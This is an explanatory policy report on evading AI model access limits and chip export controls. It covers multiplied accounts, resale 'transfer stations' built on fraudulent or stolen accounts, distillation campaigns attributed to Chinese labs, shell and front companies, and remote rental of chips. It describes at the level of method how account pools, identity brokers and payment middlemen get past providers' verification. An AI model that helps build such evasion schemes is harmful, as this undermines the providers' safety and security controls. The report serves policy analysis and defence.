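# Preventing the use of many accounts and shell companies to evade limits on AI models and computing power

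## What the limits count, and why extra accounts and companies defeat them

In artificial intelligence, access control means any rule on who may use a model or the computing power behind it, and how much they may use. AI companies set such rules for their models, cloud providers for the chips they rent out, and governments for advanced chips and, lately, some models. The reasons range from sharing scarce capacity fairly to keeping hacking tools from criminals and chips from foreign militaries.

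Nearly all of these rules count something that a provider or an official can observe, such as an account, a payment card, a company, a shipment or a training run. But they are nearly always meant to limit the person, firm or state behind it. Most evasion relies on the fact that one person, firm or state can open many accounts and own many companies.

### The limits in use

Most developers reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which their software sends requests to the provider's computers and gets answers back. Providers cap that traffic. A rate limit caps use per minute, and a quota caps it over a longer period such as a month. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the page on which the maker of the Claude models publishes its current figures, has both. The company counts requests and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) by the minute,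 and money by the month. Customers move up through usage tiers with rising caps. For the model Claude Opus 5.5 the standard figures are:

| Usage tier | Spending cap per month | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

In sustained work, customers reach the monthly spending cap first. A Start customer who sent 2,000,000 tokens every minute for thirty days would send 86.4 billion tokens, and would stay under the $500 cap only if a million tokens cost less than a cent, far below the price of any leading model. The per-minute limits restrict short bursts of use.

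New customers may begin lower still, in an Evaluation tier that Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud, and their limits rise as they build a usage history. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, deposits and purchases don't speed this up. At OpenAI, an organization moves up a tier when its total credit purchases reach a threshold. Google sets the limits on its Gemini models by the tier of a customer's project, which starts at a free tier and rises with use and spending. Free or bundled credits add to these allowances. For example, Anthropic offers $500 of API use a month with its Team subscription.

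The caps apply to an organization or a project, which in practice means something that somebody registered. OpenAI's documentation states that its limits are not set per user. Yet two of OpenAI's reasons for the limits, fair access and protection from abuse, are about users, and the limits serve those purposes only while each customer keeps to one organization.

Other limits bar some customers entirely. Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban in September 2025 to companies anywhere in the world whose ownership puts them under the control of a barred jurisdiction. Governments also impose such bans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from Anthropic's most advanced models, and that Anthropic had then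 cut off every customer. Providers rarely know a user's nationality, so a ban on foreign individuals is much harder to apply than a ban on foreign addresses.

Tiered access gives stronger models, higher limits or fewer safeguards only to customers who meet stricter conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI had started with wider access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a scheme that gave users more capability as they completed more verification, when only about 40 organizations could use Anthropic's comparable model. OpenAI later restricted access to its most advanced capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a handful of partners would get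 the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of its model Astra.

OpenAI's scheme currently has two levels. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relaxes refusals on some models for defensive work such as malware analysis, and individuals may apply. Daybreak Red covers the newest general models and specialized hacking models, and only businesses may apply. OpenAI weighs identity, trust and intended use, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. It also forbids approved customers to resell the access or share it with outsiders. The scheme depends on this ban because OpenAI approves an organization, but the danger depends on who actually uses the model.

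For chips, the main control is the export licence, the government permission a seller needs before sending a restricted product abroad. A licence covers a shipment, but remote access, which means renting chips in another country and using them over the network, involves no shipment to the user. In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule to close that gap. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in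 a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million units is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used to train AI.

Compute thresholds can also trigger a duty to report. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold measures the computing that went into one model, and the regulator wants to know about the developer.

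### Three ways for the count to miss the actor

If a provider caps each account at L and one actor holds N accounts, the actor's real cap is N × L. Under Anthropic's published limits, ten organizations in the Start tier can together spend $5,000 a month. Five Start organizations match the per-minute token allowance of one Scale customer, and 400 match its monthly spending limit. Low starting limits for newcomers raise the number of accounts the actor needs, but each added account still raises the total.

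Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If each had the Start tier's $500 monthly limit, together they could spend $10 million a month, fifty times the Scale cap. This sum is only an illustration, because the actual accounts were spread over Anthropic's own API and outside cloud platforms. An account pool is a set of many accounts that one operator runs together as a single large customer. Some pools supply transfer stations, services that resell blocked models, mostly to users in China.

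Customers can get around a threshold by dividing their demand. A customer with a Chinese parent that rents 30,000,000 units of processing performance in one data center is far over the American threshold. If it instead rents 10,000,000 in each of three unconnected data centers, and none of them has other customers of that kind, it stays under the threshold in all three. The BIS rule partly addresses this by adding up capacity across "linked data centers", facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That definition covers the arrangement most useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections among its chips. It does less about work that can be split into independent pieces, such as answering millions of separate queries. The European threshold is cumulative for each model, which helps against a developer who trains in stages, provided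 that the regulator learns that the stages belong to one model.

A barred party can also evade a ban by buying under another name, without multiplying accounts or splitting purchases. For example, a provider that refuses customers with Chinese addresses would accept a Shanghai company's wholly owned subsidiary if the subsidiary's address is in Singapore. Anthropic reported that companies from restricted regions were reaching its models this way, and it made its 2025 change in response.

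The usual fix is a 50 percent rule, which treats a company as restricted when restricted parties own half or more of it. The version that BIS (2025) describes, the Affiliates Rule, applies from 50 percent upward and adds together the stakes of owners on the government's Entity List of restricted parties, so holdings of 30 and 25 percent bring a company under it. Anthropic's numerical test, by contrast, begins above 50 percent, so a company that is exactly half Chinese-owned would pass it, though Anthropic could still refuse it on the broader ground of control.

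BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025 after about six weeks in force, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary does not automatically fall under its parent's restrictions, even when the parent owns every share.

A diligent provider might be able to look up a subsidiary's parent, but other structures are designed to make the owner hard to find. A shell company has no real business of its own, while a front company has a visible business that hides another party. Either one has a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the paperwork. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies a customer's identity before or while a provider serves it, may therefore correctly identify the company that signed up but miss its beneficial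 owner.

### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists named part of this problem long before AI companies faced it. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, John Douceur studied networks that protect data by giving copies of a task to several unknown computers. The protection fails if those computers are all the same machine. Douceur distinguished the *entity*, the actual participant, from the *identity*, the abstract representation that other participants see, and used the term Sybil attack for "the forging of multiple identities". The name comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur also asked whether a system can tell identities apart without a central authority to vouch for them. The answer affects how strong the case is for making extra identities worthless.

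For AI limits, a Sybil attack is one actor posing as many separate participants to gain more than one participant's share. The account pool is a clear example, with the accounts as identities and the operator as the entity. The Shanghai company with a single Singapore subsidiary instead presents one identity that is misleading about who is behind it. Counting identities more carefully would not catch that company, but knowing its owner would. An actor can also combine the methods by opening accounts through several companies.

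### What the extra identities are for

Some people open extra accounts to save money, by using the free tier again or by claiming a new-customer credit several times. An extra account is worth only its allowance to them, so a provider can end the practice by making each account more expensive or more trouble to get than the allowance is worth.

People in a barred place face a different comparison, because their alternative is no access at all. A student in Shanghai may need one working account and would pay more than its face value for it, while a company may need thousands, partly as spares. Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a pool, another took its place.

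The remaining motive is to hide dangerous use, such as preparation for a cyberattack. If a provider monitors each account separately, an actor who spreads the work across more accounts leaves less evidence in each one. Volume caps matter little here, because a dangerous project may need far less use than a legitimate software company needs in a day.

These motives often mix, as in the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed the campaigns to the three developers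 using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It published only a summary of that evidence, in a post where it also argued for the chip export controls it has long supported.

Its totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account. Under today's limits, a single Start customer could send that many requests in about ten seconds. The limits may have been lower at the time, and the accounts were of several kinds, but the average is so small that multiplying a per-minute allowance is very unlikely to have been the main reason for having 24,000 accounts. Spreading the traffic also made it hard to recognize and let it continue when some accounts were banned. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, would look ordinary from any one customer. It became suspicious when variations arrived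 tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

People who want the limits to work disagree about how to prevent evasion. Some would verify every customer and its beneficial owners, so that providers count actors rather than accounts from the start. Others would let people open as many accounts as they like but remove the advantage of extra ones, through pricing or by making each new account earn its privileges. Others would use payments, timing and content to detect accounts that belong together, and share the evidence among companies. Advocates of enforcement would punish resellers, because one reseller may serve many evaders. Sceptics doubt that limits on something so easy to pass along can last, whatever providers count.

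## The trade in accounts and resold access to AI models

Advocates of all these remedies rely on a small set of publications, most from 2026. AI companies have counted the accounts and exchanges they attribute to Chinese competitors, and US security agencies have named the firms they hold responsible. A researcher on Chinese technology policy has described the market in resold access from the buyers' side, and two groups of computer scientists have tested what resellers deliver.

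### The account campaigns of 2026

The 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came from three campaigns of very different size. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By that count, DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than one percent of the total.

The evidence linking each campaign to a company also differed. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the technical data that accompanies each request, and saw shared payment methods and synchronized timing across accounts. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released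 a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

How much a developer could gain from this traffic depends on the length of the exchanges, which Anthropic did not publish. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares that estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model. CNAS concludes that each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude. That is roughly right for MiniMax, whose share would be 18 to 49 times the R1 figure. But if exchanges were of similar length in all three campaigns, DeepSeek got only 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the R1 figure.

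On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection, according to a memo reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a June 10 letter to two senators, which Reuters obtained, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind on the company, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The Reuters report on Euronext says the campaign involved almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5.

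The numbers grew again in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The table lists these counts with the earlier ones. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't be added.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, where Anthropic gave a number |
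|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | disclosed in February | over 13 million | |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed in February | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February | over 150,000 | |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
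| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | |

The remaining two labs are SenseTime and, again, MiniMax, for which Anthropic gave no new totals.

The two descriptions of Alibaba also differ in usage per account. In the June letter, the average account sent about 26 exchanges a day. At the peak described in the September report, a little over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each. The June total may include every account that ever carried traffic, even those Anthropic had already banned, while the peak figure includes only the accounts in use at the time. Anthropic has not explained the difference. Account totals are therefore a poor measure of how much a company extracted.

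Anthropic also found that labs shared suppliers. When it banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic moved quickly to a second, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some traffic came from the labs' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed customers the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them.

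The same month, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made their own accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). They say the campaigns go back at least to late 2024, that the Chinese government was likely aware of them, and that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. Besides transfer stations, they describe premium subscriptions that the companies buy in bulk and share among teams of developers. They also urge American firms to pool their evidence.

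Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, nor Anthropic Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek may have used those models for later versions of V3.

The accused firms have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that distillation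 is common across the industry, which Anthropic doesn't dispute. Anthropic added SenseTime to its own list three months after Tian spoke.

### Who supplies the accounts

The labs reached Claude through transfer stations, which Anthropic's February post called commercial proxy services. The fullest public description of them is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 article by Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian drew on informal conversations, desk research and public discussion among Chinese developers. These sources are better suited to showing how the trade works than how large it is.

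Several kinds of supplier serve the stations. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Phone-number services provide the foreign numbers needed to pass sign-up checks, and payment middlemen let people in China pay American companies. Other suppliers study a provider's software to learn when its checks have changed. Brokers recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks in person.

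The transfer station takes payment through WeChat or Alipay and forwards each customer's request through an account from its pool, replacing accounts as they become unusable. The provider sees the station's location and credentials. Some customers buy wholesale and resell to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao.

Most participants handle only one or two links in the chain. When a provider shuts down a station, the station's suppliers and customers remain in place, and Qian reports that the suppliers can set up a new station within hours. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One large station, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

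Most stations disclose very little about themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, identified 17 stations. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China. Four had closed by the time the study was written. Eleven ran on open-source software for pooling credentials and billing customers, so a new operator has little to build.

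OpenRouter, an American service, also gives developers one connection to many companies' models, but unlike a transfer station, it discloses where it sends requests and has commercial agreements with the providers. Zhang and colleagues excluded such services from their count, which covered only services that sold access on their own credentials, got around the providers' regional restrictions and did not document where the access came from.

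### Why the price is so low

According to Qian, resellers usually charge one yuan (about 14 cents) for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Across the market, discounts run from 70 to 90 percent, and some sellers charge as little as 5 percent of the official price. A reseller who pays full price could not charge so little. Chinese developers explain these prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals," meaning that the operator profits from cheap access, from giving customers less than they paid for, and from their data.

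Cheap access comes partly from the provider's own offers. Anthropic gives new API accounts a $5 credit, so registering accounts in bulk produces a supply of credit to resell. A station that relied on these credits alone would need 2,000 new accounts to supply $10,000 worth of tokens, which helps explain why account merchants work in bulk. Stations also resell other customers' unused allowances and take advantage of corporate and educational discounts.

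Shared subscriptions take advantage of flat pricing. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200, and the same use through the API would cost far more. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan used to its limit yields tokens worth $2,000 at API prices. An operator who splits it among several customers then pays a tenth of the API price. A flat price suits a provider when most subscribers stay well below the limit, but the operator has an incentive to use the whole allowance.

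Some accounts cost the operator almost nothing because someone else pays. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found resellers using stolen credit cards, disputing card charges to get their money back, and sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Anthropic's September report likewise describes networks that rely on false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. The share of the supply that is stolen is unknown, and Qian found it difficult to verify. Anthropic knows most about the accounts it has caught, and an account opened with a stolen card is probably more likely to be caught than one with an honestly purchased subscription, so its evidence may overstate that share.

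The second way to profit is to deliver less than the customer paid for. A customer who selects an expensive Claude model may get answers from a cheaper one, or from a Chinese model under a false label. A station can also inflate the token counts it bills for. Some of the excess charges may be unintentional, since a station that keeps switching accounts loses the discount that providers give for recently processed text.

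The third is to save customers' requests and the models' answers, then sell them as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers say this is the real source of profit and reselling access is merely a way to attract customers. That would explain the lowest prices, but in May Qian could not verify that operators systematically collected and sold logs, or identify the buyers.

### What buyers actually receive

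Zhang and colleagues identified 17 proxy services through the code behind 187 academic papers but tested only three in depth. Qian cites them as having audited 17 proxies and found widespread model swapping. They tested eight models on each of the three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (pairs of a service and a model). They used a fingerprinting tool to send each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compare the answers with profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a different model from the one the seller advertised.

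The tool is fairly reliable. In a controlled test, where the researchers knew which model was answering, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of endpoints serving the advertised model, so error alone would produce about one false flag among 24 endpoints. Six of the 11 mismatches pointed to a clearly weaker model, such as the small open model GLM-4-9B in place of GPT-5, or DeepSeek's ordinary chat model in place of its reasoning model. The other five pointed to a newer or more expensive model, or to another version of the same one. For example, one customer who ordered GPT-5-mini seemed to be getting the full GPT-5. Careless routing would explain those five better than fraud.

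In the study's best-known result, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the three services. Qian uses this to illustrate model swapping, but the fingerprinting tool identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, so the evidence doesn't point to a swap. The three services also agreed with the official answers at almost identical rates, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

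A newer study of more services, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the real models usually get right and cheaper models often miss. It flagged seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. With groups this small, a gap that wide would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. At one cheap service, answers labeled as Opus 5 were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent from Anthropic directly. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag.

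The method can miss partial substitution. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers in place of Astra, the test flagged the substitution only 4 percent of the time. The sample is also weak evidence about the Chinese market, because the researchers chose services with English interfaces that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States.

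The researchers found direct evidence of inflated token counts. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. At one of them, the researchers could confirm from the account balance that the extra tokens were billed. Even with the smallest surplus, the input for a 1,000-token request would cost more at a service charging 30 percent of the official rate than at the official API. The researchers could not tell whether the surplus came from hidden instructions that the reseller adds to each request or from false accounting.

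Substitution also means that sales figures, such as CNAS's 50,000 transactions, don't show how many people got access to a blocked model. When a station passes off a Chinese model as Claude, it harms only the customer, and no one evades Anthropic's restrictions.

### Who buys

Most customers seem to be ordinary users. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers, individual developers and hobbyists, and CNAS describes a similarly broad customer base. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, calls the distillation campaigns an offshoot of this grey market. No one has published a count of customers, but Zhang and colleagues measured use among AI researchers. Of 92 projects from two major 2024 AI conferences whose code used a language model's API, 21 used at least one of the unofficial services. In the wider set of 187 papers, most authors worked at institutions in places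 such as China, where the official services are restricted.

That describes the number of buyers, but traffic may be distributed very differently. A student may send a few hundred requests a month, while Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba alone. Ordinary customers could easily be the great majority of buyers and still account for a minority of the tokens. Nobody outside the providers and the stations has the data to check this.

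Resellers also have a few customers other than hobbyists and AI labs. Anthropic investigated what looked like a single account and found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for research at a state-associated laboratory on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. Anthropic considered the work to have both medical and harmful uses. The operators of a network of dating apps where AI personas posed as real people also got their access through Chinese resellers.

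The mixture of customers has two interpretations. Anthropic wrote in February that a proxy network mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests "to make detection harder", which implies that ordinary customers serve as camouflage. Qian argues that ordinary customers are the business, and that American descriptions mistake a large public market for a tool used by a few labs. The prices and open advertising support Qian's interpretation for most stations. Stations have to attract ordinary customers, and a service built only to hide a lab's traffic would have little reason to compete on price.

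The September report shows that a lab can also benefit from stations it doesn't run. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, bought from outside vendors. SenseTime had also used Claude to write the software for processing that data, which may be how Anthropic found out. SenseTime is the first named buyer in a trade that Qian could not verify in May, but the evidence is Anthropic's own account and doesn't show how common the practice is. A lab that buys transcripts needs no accounts of its own, so limits on accounts don't apply to it directly.

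Anthropic reports that one lab, MiniMax, set up its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious links to the lab. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect training data.

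## Front companies, subsidiaries and rented computing power

A lab that collects another company's answers still needs chips to train its own models. The best chips are mostly Nvidia's, and since October 2022 exporting them to China has required a licence from BIS. A barred developer can still get computing power through other companies. A front company can buy chips and divert them to China, a foreign subsidiary can buy them openly and use them abroad, or a foreign cloud firm can rent out remote access to its chips. Diversion to China without a licence has been illegal under US law since the controls began. Sales to subsidiaries have needed a licence since 2023, although the rule's status was unclear for a year. Renting was generally lawful until November 19, 2026.

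### Front companies that divert chips

An American dealer needs no export licence to sell chips to another American company, because nothing leaves the country. Shipping the chips abroad does require a licence, but a front company that intends to break the law won't apply for one. BIS may therefore have no record of the purchase until investigators find it.

Between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors brought four cases that together concern about $974 million of Nvidia hardware. Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, most closely fits the usual idea of a front company. The Justice Department charged four people in November 2025, alleging that two of them owned Janford and used it to buy chips for China, and that it had never done any real estate business. By the government's account, 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators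 stopped two more shipments, which contained ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 of the newer H200 chips. The defendants allegedly received about $3.9 million from China by wire transfer, less than half a percent of the value of the hardware in the four cases.

Larger sums moved through companies that looked more like ordinary technology businesses. In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced that Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million of the money came from China. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, which was not a defendant. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers that were really for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.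 The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones to satisfy inspectors.

Because of a gap in the licensing rules, sellers could ship servers to most of Southeast Asia without a licence. The alleged crime in the Super Micro case therefore depended on what the sellers knew about where the servers would go next.

Singapore has prosecuted similar conduct under its own fraud law. In July 2026, it charged four firms with false representation, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Servers from the American makers Dell and Super Micro, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. The authorities seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars. In November, they brought 41 charges against a fifth individual, a company director, over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If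 each server held eight chips, a common configuration, the total would be more than 7,300.

Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, traces the affair to a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third parties in other countries. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs stated in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Its prosecutors have to show dishonesty toward a supplier, whatever happened to the chips afterwards. They have a case if the supplier asked where the servers were going and got a false answer, but may not if the supplier never asked.

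National sales figures are little help in finding diverted chips because they can reflect where customers are billed rather than where the chips go. In one quarter, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings, second only to the United States. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told Parliament that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. A customer can be billed in one country and receive the goods in another for ordinary business reasons, so the gap between the two figures isn't evidence of smuggling.

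The prosecutions probably cover a small part of the trade. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips went to China in violation of the controls in 2025, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls* (2026). At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the hardware in the four US cases would amount to about 32,000 chips, or 11 percent of the low estimate and 2 percent of the high one. The comparison is rough because some of the shipments in the four cases took place in 2024, and because Epoch AI based its estimate on indictments and investigative reports.

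Culper Research, a short seller, claimed in May that Chinese users still account for about 20 percent of Nvidia's chip sales. Short sellers profit when a share price falls. Culper's figure also combines illegal diversion with sales through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and some of those sales may have been legal.

### Subsidiaries and licensed buyers

The controls of October 2022 depended on the chips' destination. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips that its parent in Shanghai could not, provided the chips stayed out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap when it took effect in November 2023. Since then, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to any subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered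 there, wherever the subsidiary is located.

Unlike the Affiliates Rule, this headquarters test depends on where a group's top company is based, not on a list of restricted parties. For advanced chips, it therefore still covers the foreign subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, even while BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule.

A later rule raised doubt about the test. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and new controls on some model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

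*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would rescind it. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future". The unenforced text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether the parts that restated older BIS policy still applied.

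On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement remained fully in force, even for subsidiaries outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) calls this a reminder that dropping the Diffusion Rule had left the earlier regulations in place. On that view, anyone who sold advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary without a licence between the 2025 announcement and the 2026 guidance broke the law. A seller who had read the announcement as allowing such sales could reply that BIS caused the confusion and took more than a year to clear it up. The number of chips sold on that reading is unknown.

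The test also works only if a company has a parent. According to prosecutors, Janford had none, so a seller who checked only for a Chinese parent would have found nothing wrong.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible in January for Chinese companies to buy, under license, chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's best products. CNN reported that the US government had approved several buyers and was collecting a quarter of the revenue. Some of the licensed buyers reportedly had empty offices. An empty office doesn't prove diversion, since a purchasing company may not need staff at its address, but it leaves unclear who will use the chips.

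### Rented chips

A developer can rent chips remotely without smuggling them or buying them through a subsidiary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Wiley concludes that, until November 2026, US controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence.

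The rules applied to the data center's purchase of the chips. But a Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese parent could lawfully buy the chips, keep them in Malaysia and rent all of them to a developer in Beijing.

Renting chips can be nearly as good for a developer as owning them, since engineers can run training from anywhere with a fast connection. The drawbacks are that the cloud company can end the contract and that the developer's data and models sit on someone else's machines. When a front company diverts chips, an inspector can in principle notice that they are missing from the place where the buyer said they would be. Rented chips stay where they should be, so officials can tell who is using them only from the cloud company's customer records and network traffic.

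### Megaspeed

These routes can be hard to tell apart, as the investigations of Megaspeed International show. According to CNN, this Singapore company went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years. Trade records show that it bought more than $4 billion in chips and equipment from Nvidia, more than four times the value of the hardware in the four US prosecutions. It installed the chips in data centers across Southeast Asia. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) reported on whether the company is a front for the Chinese government.

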